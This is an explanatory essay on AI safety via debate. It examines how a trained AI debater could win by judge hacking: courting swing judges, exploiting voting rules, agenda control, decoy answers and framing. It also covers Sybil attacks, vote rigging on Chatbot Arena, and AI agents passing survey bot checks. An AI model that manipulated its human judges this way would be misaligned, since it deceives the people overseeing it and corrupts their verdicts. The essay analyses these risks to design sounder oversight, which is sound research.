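# How AI debaters can win by targeting decisive judges or exploiting the voting rule

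## AI debate, its judges and the ways a verdict can be steered

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or even check. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a person reads the argument and picks a winner, and training strengthens the winning behaviour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI. People can train a system by approving or rejecting what it does only if they can tell good behaviour from bad, and the three researchers expected advanced systems to do work too complicated for people to judge.

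### The debate game and its honesty claim

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the transcript, meaning the whole exchange, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

After training, a system can stop at step 2 and give its answer. The argument is meant to shape that answer, since a debater should not open with a bad answer if it expects its opponent to expose it. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later experiments often assign them opposite answers.

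Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of dispute until one debater has nothing left to say that would change her mind, so she never sees most of the possible arguments.

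Another of their examples shows more clearly how a weak judge might supervise a much stronger debater. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge cannot count, and gives a figure for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After about thirty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE (problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take), provided both debaters play perfectly. Without an opponent to attack the answer, she can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The honest debater may need an exponential number of steps in this scheme. *Scalable AI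 Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented protocols that cut this to a polynomial number.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that training will end with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that if lies are easier to refute than to tell, a judge who always votes against a debater caught lying gives a perfect debater no reason to lie.

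In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels the debaters chose, though the second figure fell to 74.4% when the debater arguing for the wrong digit did not have to name it in advance. More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed human judges debates about obscure scientific and technical developments. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer with no opponent.

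### What a contested question takes away

In both experiments the researchers could tell that debate had helped because they knew the right answer. Knowing the answer also lets researchers tell when a verdict is wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote the speeches of one debater, sometimes the culprit's accuser and sometimes the other, to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

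A contested question is a question of value, strategy or judgment on which informed people disagree and no answer key exists. One example is whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. If the same experiment were run on this question, a shift of 8.6 points would look like eight or nine judges in a hundred finding one side more convincing, and the effect of a good argument would look the same.

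The problem is more fundamental than measurement. The prime-number debate ends in a fact that any judge can check. A debate on the road charge will include many checkable facts, and a debater who lies about them can still get caught. But it may well end on whether cleaner air is worth a cost that falls mostly on people who live far out, and the judges will disagree about that even if they agree on every fact. A debater can win that exchange without saying anything false, and which debater wins will depend on who is judging.

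The people who proposed debate were aware of these problems. Irving and colleagues wrote that one could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, listed value-laden questions among what still needed testing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check.

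Much of the later research uses questions that have correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers only domains where someone can verify the result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to questions without agreed answers, with judges who held opposed beliefs about COVID-19, but it still measures their accuracy against an answer key (70.1% for humans with debate). *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes outputs with an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality". An exception is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which uses subjective questions. These have no answer key, so its result concerns persuasion rather than accuracy.

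### Nine judges and three ways to count them

If the verdict depends on who is judging, the operator of a debate has to choose the judges and also an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns their individual votes into one verdict. Take nine judges for the road charge, with answer A in favour of it. Suppose that after an ordinary debate, in which neither side has tailored anything to anyone, they have these chances of voting for A:

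| Judges | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|
| Camp X | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 |
| Centre judge | 0.50 |
| Camp Y | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

The numbers are invented. A camp is a group of judges who usually agree with one another and disagree with another group. The centre judge is the median judge; four others lean further towards A and four lean further away. The votes are independent given these chances, so learning how one judge voted doesn't help predict another's vote.

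With a single judge, A's chance of winning is the chance that she votes for A, which can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the judge. If the operator draws the judge at random, A's chance averages 0.50, but it is still only 0.10 with the least favorable judge.

With a majority panel, all nine judges vote and five votes win. A collects 4.5 votes on average. Each camp X judge's chance of voting for A is offset by that of a camp Y judge (0.90 and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.15, and so on), so A's chance of winning is again exactly 0.50, but it no longer depends on which one judge is drawn. Irving and colleagues list a majority vote of randomly chosen judges first among possible remedies for belief bias, people's tendency to grade an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Carro and colleagues tried voting with small groups of people and got 62.5% accuracy after the debate, against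 57.6% for judges deciding alone, though they regard their multi-judge results as preliminary. Their debaters were also never told what any judge believed beforehand, so they could not tailor their arguments to the panel's beliefs.

Under a bridging rule, an answer wins only with support from opposing camps. Suppose the four judges in camp X and the centre judge vote for answer A, and the four judges in camp Y vote against it. A would win a majority vote by 5 to 4, but under a bridging rule neither answer wins, and the operator may have no verdict. Bridging rules differ in how much support they require and in how they identify the camps.

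### Three ways to steer a verdict

Step 5 of the game rewards a debater only for winning. Irving and colleagues conceded that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the debaters could collude on a consistent pair of lies. A trained debater therefore has a reason to use any tactic that wins, including judge hacking, which means exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of having the better case. Carro and colleagues report that judge hacking occurred in earlier training experiments.

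One tactic is to persuade particular judges. Under majority rule, a debater arguing for A gains little by trying to persuade the judge at 0.90, who is already nearly certain, or the judge at 0.10, who is unlikely to be won over. The centre judge is a swing judge, one whose vote is still open. She may also be pivotal, meaning that her vote changes the verdict given how the others vote. It therefore makes sense for the debater to write the whole transcript for her.

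A debater can also exploit the aggregation rule by knowing how votes are combined, even without insight into how any judge thinks. Under majority voting, winning 5 to 4 is as good as winning 9 to 0, so a debater sure of five votes can ignore the other four judges' objections. Under a bridging rule, which requires support from opposing camps, a debater can stop A without refuting it by making the road charge feel like a fight between camps. In practice, exploiting the rule overlaps with targeting decisive judges, since the centre judge is worth courting only because of how a majority vote works.

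Changing who judges can also steer a verdict. Replacing the judge at 0.10 with another at 0.90 raises A's expected votes from 4.5 to 5.3 and its chance of a majority from 0.50 to about 0.76, without anyone making an argument. A debater confined to a transcript would usually need an accomplice for this, but people who want its answer to win can fill an open panel with fake accounts, arrange for a friendly judge, or remove an unfriendly one. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim that jury selection decides the case.

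### Advocacy and manipulation

Changing the panel to suit an answer is plainly cheating, but adapting to a judge need not be. Suppose the centre judge worries that the road charge will hit cleaners who drive in before the buses start. A debater who notices this and explains that the scheme exempts journeys before 6 a.m. has adapted to her, and has done an advocate's job by answering a real doubt that bore on the question.

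It becomes manipulation when what persuades her does not bear on the question. The debater might flatter her, bury her in technical terms, or let her believe that the exemption is permanent when it lapses after a year. A reasonable test is whether the appeal would still persuade her if she knew why the debater had chosen it, and if the opponent and the other eight judges could see it. The answer about the cleaners passes this test, but the half-truth about the exemption fails once the opponent points out that the exemption lapses. This is a good reason to have one public transcript and no private messages to judges.

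Most of the four devices that Liu and colleagues tested fall on the wrong side of this line: needless jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, and anchoring, which relies on judges giving more weight to what they read first. The estimated effects of the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. Extra length had the highest estimate, but the longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length. The researchers had also kept only speeches that moved at least one AI judge in earlier screening, so the 8.6-point figure does not estimate the average effect of rhetoric.

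They also asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and they had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This fits the idea that manipulation weakens once the judge notices it, but people who were never persuaded may also have found it easier to tell which side was using tricks.

### Would a fresh panel agree?

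An operator can't tell a debater's intentions from a transcript, but can test whether a fresh panel reading the same transcript would reach the same verdict. A fresh panel is drawn from the same population of judges but includes nobody who took part in training or in the original verdict. If the debater won by learning one judge's weaknesses, most new judges won't share them, and support for its answer should fall. If someone packed the original panel, drawing a new one removes that advantage. A good answer to a common doubt should persuade the new judges too.

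One reversal proves little, because two honest panels with the chances in the table would disagree half the time. The operator therefore has to compare vote shares across several panels. Fresh panels that vote under the same aggregation rule will still reproduce any fault in that rule.

The more serious limit is that a whole population can share a bias. Liu and colleagues did not personalise their devices, which worked on strangers recruited online and would presumably work on others from the same website. The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A fresh panel would read the same transcript in the same order, so it would probably be biased in the same way.

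AI judges can share nearly all their errors, in which case adding more of them barely helps. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's error as ε(1−ε)[1+(K−1)ρ]/K, for K judges with error rate ε and an average correlation ρ between their errors. With nine judges, the variance is a ninth of the figure for one judge if their errors are uncorrelated, and five ninths if the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the other eight judges add nothing. The best of ten three-model juries in that study beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from going from three AI judges to seven. When the judges were copies of one model and most had the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, so a new panel made of more copies would be barely independent of the first.

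An operator could bring in judges from a different population. But if the two populations differ on a contested question, one of them may be biased, or they may disagree about what matters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values, roughly, as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after correction by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. By that definition, a leaning that judges share is an error if they would abandon it on reflection, and one more reading of the same transcript is a weak substitute for reflection.

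## Fixing the question and the candidate answers

An operator setting up a panel first has to decide which answers the judges will choose between. If a question has more than two plausible answers, whoever supplies the list, or sets the order in which the judges vote on it, can often pick the winner. This is called agenda control, and it works even when every judge votes honestly and no debater misleads anyone. Bringing in a new panel won't reveal it if the new judges get the same list in the same order.

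### How the order of the votes picks the winner

Suppose three judges consider three answers to the road-charge question. A is to charge drivers all day, B is to charge them only at rush hour, and C is not to charge them at all.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

None of these rankings is odd. Judge 3, for instance, opposes any charge but thinks an all-day charge would at least be simple. Yet judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each answer loses to one of the others by 2 to 1. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

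Now suppose the judges vote on two answers and then vote between the winner and the remaining answer. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The answer that enters last always wins, so an operator who favours A only has to schedule B against C first.

If three judges each ranked three answers at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in eighteen. But someone who can write new answers can design them to produce a cycle.

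### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey worked out how far this can go. Suppose the answers differ only in the size of the charge and the number of hours a day it applies. Judge 1 would like $5 for 5 hours, judge 2 would like $15 for 5 hours, and judge 3 would like $10 for 14 hours. Each judge prefers the answer closest to her ideal on a graph where a dollar counts as much as an hour. The table gives the distances. In each row after the first, two of the three judges are closer to the new proposal than to the one above it.

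| Proposal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for 8 hours | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| $10 for 3 hours | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| $1 for 8 hours | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| $19 for 18 hours | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |

After three majority votes, the panel has moved from a compromise to a proposal that all three judges like less.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if no proposal can survive a majority vote against every other, then all proposals belong to one cycle, and some series of votes leads from any of them to any other. The proof assumes that proposals vary continuously in at least two dimensions, that judges prefer whatever is closer to their ideal, and that they vote honestly at each step. In two dimensions, an unbeatable proposal exists only if the judges' ideals happen to balance around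 it, which is unusual, so there is normally a cycle. In one dimension, an unbeatable proposal always exists. For example, if the judges disagreed only about the size of the charge, the median judge's preferred sum would beat any other.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey replaced the distance assumption with the much weaker assumptions that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. He again found that an agenda can lead to almost any proposal, including ones that everyone likes less than some alternative.

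The theorem establishes that a path exists, but not that a debater could lead a panel along it. The debater would have to know the judges' preferences, be free to make as many proposals as it liked, and face judges who never look ahead. Someone could also undo the sequence in the table by proposing $10 for 8 hours again, which would beat $19 for 18 hours by 3 to 0. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a group towards the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than moving it away, and they expected plausible agendas to end near the centre. A debater would still have room to choose among the central answers.

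### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to choose its fleet of aircraft. According to their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong, conflicting opinions about these. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott drew up an order of questions that they expected to lead to the fleet they favoured, and the club chose that fleet. They published the case in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977).

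One meeting of one club can't show what the members would have chosen under a different agenda, so Levine and Plott also ran experiments. They concluded that within a range of circumstances a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide that range was.

Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed a further experiment to encourage discussion within the group, and the agenda, or order of the questions, remained a predominant influence on the outcome. However, the discussion was among the voters, and no opponent had the job of pointing out the agenda's effect. A debater could do that if the rules allowed arguments about procedure.

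### Splitting the other side's vote

Agenda control can work in a single vote. Suppose 100 judges each vote for one answer, and A loses to B by 40 to 60. Someone then adds a near-copy of B that starts the charge at 7.15 instead of 7.00. If B's supporters divide evenly, B and its copy get 30 votes each and A wins with 40, even though 60 judges still prefer either of them to A.

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, admits to doing this at age 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

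He defined clones as a set of candidates that every voter ranks next to one another, with no other candidate between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether any given outside candidate wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

A debater arguing for A should copy B when judges vote for a single answer, but should copy A under the Borda count. Under that rule, an answer gets one point from each judge for every answer she ranks below it. With only A and B on the list, B wins by 60 points to 40. Now add a copy of A that every judge ranks just below A. The 40 judges who prefer A give it two points each and the other 60 give it one each, for a total of 140. B gets two points from each of its 60 supporters and none from the other judges, for a total of 120, so A wins.

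### What Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite imply

Ideally, adding an answer would change the result only if that answer won. The economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition is close to this. It requires the panel's ranking of A against B to depend only on how the judges rank those two. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more answers, a rule can meet this condition, respect unanimous preferences, and produce a ranking without cycles for every possible set of judges' rankings only if it copies one judge.

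This implies that a panel whose debaters write the options will always have some weak point, because any rule that combines rankings without a dictator will sometimes let a third answer change which of two others comes out ahead. It doesn't imply that such cases are common, that a debater can find them, or that all rules are equally bad. It applies only when judges rank three or more answers. If they instead score each answer from 0 to 100, the average scores of A and B can stay the same when a debater adds C, but only if the judges don't rescore A and B after seeing C.

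The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any rule that uses rankings to pick one winner, without chance, and under which at least three answers could win. Under such a rule, either one judge always gets her way, or some judge can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking. Judge 1 in the first table can do this when the panel starts with A against B. If everyone votes honestly, her last choice, C, wins. If she votes for B in the first round instead, B beats A and then beats C.

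So with three or more answers, no such rule can guarantee that a judge does best by voting honestly. Judges may still vote honestly, since misreporting helps them only if they care about the result and can guess how others will vote. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting on two answers, or to letting one judge's ballot, drawn at random, decide the result.

The theorem doesn't cover debaters who add answers to the list. The nearest equivalent for them is independence of clones, which Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, interpret as protection against strategic manipulation by the candidates. Unlike Arrow's condition, independence of clones is a property an operator can actually obtain.

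### The same option in different words

Whoever writes the answers also chooses how to describe them. A city could charge $10 and give small cars a $5 discount, or charge $5 and add a $5 surcharge for large cars. If every car is either small or large, each driver pays the same under both schemes, but judges may still prefer one.

The best-known experiment on this is in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600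 would. The programmes were the same, but the first got 72% support when described in terms of lives saved and 22% when described in terms of deaths. Neither choice is a mistake, so checking people's answers against an answer key would not have revealed that anything was wrong.

Later studies have found the effect again, though it is usually smaller than in the original experiment. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples and found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. *To save or lose?* (2022) covered 102,830 people in 49 countries and found the effect in every country. The average effect was about as large as the gap between 65% and 35%.

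However, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave 1,000 Americans a version about COVID-19 restrictions in autumn 2020 and found a difference of only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the 11 other estimates he compared this with, all from the same year, showed a substantial effect, so an operator should still expect wording to matter.

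People in these studies read one description, and nobody argued for a different one. In a debate, the opponent can restate the option, which ought to help but may not restore a neutral starting point. Gaines also gave some participants a version that mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths. They chose the certain option more often than people who read either description alone, although one might have expected their rate to fall between the other two.

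### The operator's options and their costs

If the debaters write their own answers, as in the original proposal, they can contribute ideas the operator would have missed, but they can also submit decoys. Copying is harder if the operator allows each debater only one answer and collects them all before revealing any, since a debater can't easily split support for an answer it hasn't read. However, two copies of the same model may still guess each other's answers, and neither debater can improve its answer after seeing the other's. If the operator writes the list instead, the debaters can't submit decoys, but the operator gains agenda control and may leave out the answer most judges would have preferred.

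Neutral wording has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what is neutral. The operator could require both debaters to approve the text, but one might refuse every draft until it gets a favourable one. A better check is to give two wordings to two random groups of people and compare their votes. The operator needs about 390 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 45% at the usual significance level, so a panel of nine is too small to run this test.

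Randomising is easy, and it works well for the order in which judges read the answers. Each judge can get a different order, so any advantage from coming first should roughly cancel out over a large panel. But all judges have to share the same order of successive votes. In the three-judge cycle, randomising that order gives each answer a one-in-three chance of winning. Nobody can rig a random order, but the verdict then depends on chance, and the operator should say so.

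Comparing every pair of answers removes the need for a voting order. If one answer beats each of the others, it should win. Three answers require three comparisons, ten require 45, and 300 fleets of aircraft would require 44,850. Judges can avoid voting on each pair by ranking all the answers once, but ranking ten answers carefully is hard, and holding a separate debate on every pair would take far more work. The operator still needs a rule for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

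Tideman proposed ranked pairs for this purpose. Suppose four of nine judges rank the answers A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and three rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and ignores any that contradict those it has already kept. It keeps A over B and B over C and ignores C over A, so A wins. When majorities are equal, as in the three-judge cycle, the rule needs a tie-break. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) provides one that makes the rule fully independent of clones.

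Of the 13 older rules that Tideman examined, only two were independent of clones. One declares a tie whenever there is a cycle among the leading candidates. The other is the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. In the 40-30-30 example, one version of B is eliminated and the other wins by 60 to 40. But the alternative vote can eliminate an answer that would have beaten every other one head to head, and an answer can lose because a judge moved it up her ranking. The second fault is particularly bad for training because a debater could lose its reward by persuading a judge.

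Ranked pairs has neither fault, but it is harder to explain. Tideman himself thought the simpler minimax rule might be good enough for most electorates. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and it fails only in rare cases with three or more clones.

A debater may still be able to exploit a clone-proof rule with an imperfect clone. If even one judge in a hundred ranks A between B and its copy, the two are no longer clones and the guarantee doesn't apply. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that with at least four candidates, none of the clone-proof rules it covers is safe from near-copies in general, though the results for three candidates are better. In data from Scottish local elections, small juries and figure-skating judges, the closer a near-copy was to a perfect clone, the less likely its removal was to change the result. Clone-proof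 rules therefore protect against decoys that are exact copies, but less so against looser copies.

They also don't stop a debater from adding an answer that isn't a clone. With only A and C on the list, the nine judges above would choose C by 5 to 4. Once a debater adds B, ranked pairs picks A, even though no judge has changed how she ranks A against C. Arrow's theorem makes cases like this unavoidable.

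The operator can avoid cycles and vote splitting by asking a yes-or-no question. Then, under majority rule, a judge who cares about the verdict has no reason to vote against her real preference. But if the question is whether to charge all day, judge 2, who prefers a rush-hour charge, and judge 3, who wants no charge, both vote no despite wanting different things. Asking about each answer separately doesn't solve this. If each of the three judges says yes only to her first choice, the panel rejects A, B and C by 2 to 1, even though the city has to choose one of them.

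Yes-or-no questions are also sensitive to wording. In an American survey from 1941, 62% of people said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues replicated this as well, with a larger effect than the original. They also replicated an older finding that people are more willing to admit another country's reporters if they have first said whether that country should admit theirs. The order of a series of yes-or-no questions can therefore affect the answers, as an agenda does, and if the questions are parts of a single claim, how the claim is divided can matter too.

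For a question with two real alternatives, a yes-or-no vote is still the best choice, ideally with the wording reversed for half the judges. With more than two, somebody has to choose which two the panel will see, and that person has most of the power that the format was supposed to remove. In that case the operator would do better to collect full rankings and publish every head-to-head result, so each losing side can check whether the winner beat its answer.

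## Admitting judges to an open pool

Once the question and answers are settled, the operator needs judges, and the cheapest way to find them is to put up a website and let anyone join. That can bring in many judges from many backgrounds, but the operator sees only accounts, and one person can hold several. In a Sybil attack, one actor votes many times through identities that appear to be different people. This works against any rule that gives each account an equal vote, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone or even read the debate.

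### Why accounts are hard to tell from people

John Douceur analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for networks that store several copies of a file with strangers, in case one of them fails or cheats. The extra copies give no protection if the strangers are all the same machine. Douceur asked how a member of such a network could discover this without a trusted agency to certify identities.

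The operator can test whether applicants are separate participants by setting a task that one participant could not do for all of them. Suppose each applicant's computer must solve a puzzle within an hour, and the puzzle is easy enough for a cheap laptop. An attacker with ten times a laptop's computing power can then pass as ten judges. This limit holds only if all applicants take the test at the same time. Otherwise, one attacker can retake it repeatedly and create any number of judges.

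Existing judges could vouch for new ones instead. But if three judges must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three accounts into the pool can use them to admit as many more as he likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

His proofs concern computers, and people have limits that computers lack, such as being unable to sit in two interview rooms at once. But someone has to run the interviews and record who attended, and that person becomes the central authority.

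### What it costs to reverse a verdict

Suppose 100 honest judges favour B over A by 60 to 40. The margin is 20, so 20 false votes for A produce a tie and 21 make A the winner. An attacker who adds votes needs one more than the margin, so two added judges can overturn a 5 to 4 verdict. If the panel's size is fixed and each false judge replaces someone who would have voted for B, 11 are enough to overturn the 60 to 40 verdict, because each replacement takes a vote from B and gives one to A.

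A needs a smaller share of false votes to win when honest judges are closely split. If A's share among honest judges is p and a fraction f of all votes are false votes for A, then A's total share is f + (1 − f)p. This exceeds one half when f is greater than (½ − p)/(1 − p). If A has 40% of the honest votes, just over a sixth of all votes must be false. At 45% the figure is an eleventh, and at 49% it is about 2%.

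Drawing a small panel at random from a large pool doesn't solve the problem. If each honest judge has a 40% chance of voting for A, A wins a nine-judge majority 27% of the time. If a tenth of the pool consists of false judges who always vote for A, A wins 40% of the time.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give a formula for the cost of an attack. For N actions, with at most m per account, it is

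⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + any one-off cost of preparation.

The brackets mean rounding up. In a single debate with one vote per account, m is 1, so reversing the 60 to 40 verdict takes 21 accounts. At an invented price of $5 per account, including its vote, the attacker pays $105. With 1,000 judges and the same split, he needs 201 accounts and pays $1,005, so the price rises only roughly in proportion to the size of the panel.

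### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

The operator could instead look for an aggregation rule under which a second account gives a voter no advantage. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter benefits from casting additional votes, and it satisfies participation if no voter benefits from not voting.

These two conditions are very restrictive. When answers A and B each have at least one vote, consider the effect of one more vote for A. If it raised A's chance of winning, a supporter of A would gain by opening a second account. If it lowered A's chance, a supporter of A would sometimes do better not to vote. So another vote for A can't change either answer's chance, and the same is true of another vote for B. A must therefore have the same chance at 999 to 1 as at 1 to 1, and if the rule treats both answers alike, that chance is one half.

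Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* proves the general result for rules that treat all voters and all answers alike. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an answer at random. Otherwise it draws two answers at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree. Voters will nearly always disagree on a contested question, so the verdict would be close to random.

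In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) considered rules that don't involve chance and attackers who can only repeat their own ballot. They found that a rule satisfying both conditions cannot treat all the answers alike. One rule that satisfies both leaves the roads free unless every judge votes for the charge. Nobody gains from a second account under this rule, but a single opponent can block the charge, and whoever chose the default strongly influences the verdict.

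The operator must therefore give up either majority rule or equal treatment of the answers, or make additional identities expensive. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews alternative models that avoid some of the negative results, and theorists have found more responsive rules for cases where voting has a cost. An operator who wants to keep majority rule must make the attack cost more than the verdict is worth to the attacker.

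### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, already lets the public judge AI systems. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other.

An attacker who wants to promote a model must first be able to recognise its replies. Huang and colleagues could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested. They then added false votes to a simulation of the site built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes, although the model already had 47,703 genuine votes. Moving a model from 129th place to 125th took 381 false votes. They estimated that an attack on a site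 with no defences would cost about $440, almost all of it for building the tool that recognises the model. The real site already had some defences, including bot detection, and its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

This attacker votes only when his model appears, which happens in about one comparison in a hundred. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that he can also benefit from voting in the other comparisons. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can change his model's ranking. In the paper's simulation, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places on average when the attacker used every comparison, and by about four when he used only those involving his model.

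*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 100,000 votes covering 55 models. False votes equal to about 10% of the total raised some models by up to 20 places, and less than 2% was enough for gains of two or three places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as in the simple majority calculation.

All three studies used past votes, so none of them shows that an attacker could get this many votes past a live site's defences. A debate panel would be easier to rig in some ways. The transcript shows which debater is arguing for A, so the attacker would not have to recognise either one, and he would need far fewer votes. However, he would have to get his accounts onto the right panel.

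Fleisig and colleagues also moved models up by as much as 15 places without any dishonest votes, by adding genuine comparisons in a language in which the target model did well. One model rose from 33rd to 18th after they added Hungarian prompts. A debate pool has a similar weakness if judges choose their own debates. Supporters of the road charge could invite a thousand real people who sincerely agree with them, and all of them would pass an identity check.

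### AI respondents and the people who use them

Running many false accounts used to take either many people or crude software. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and gives coherent answers. The agent passed 99.8% of its tests, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions meant to expose machines by asking for something that few people could do.

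Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel. Survey companies track accounts over time, check devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys, and Westwood didn't test his agent against all of these checks. He also withheld his code, so others can't repeat the test. The journal that published his study rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound. An open debate pool with no account history is much closer to what Westwood tested.

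Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also funded by Prolific, that tried to measure how common AI respondents are. The study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thought the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts because their quality was poor, while the chatbots his team tried did better than people on nearly every measure.

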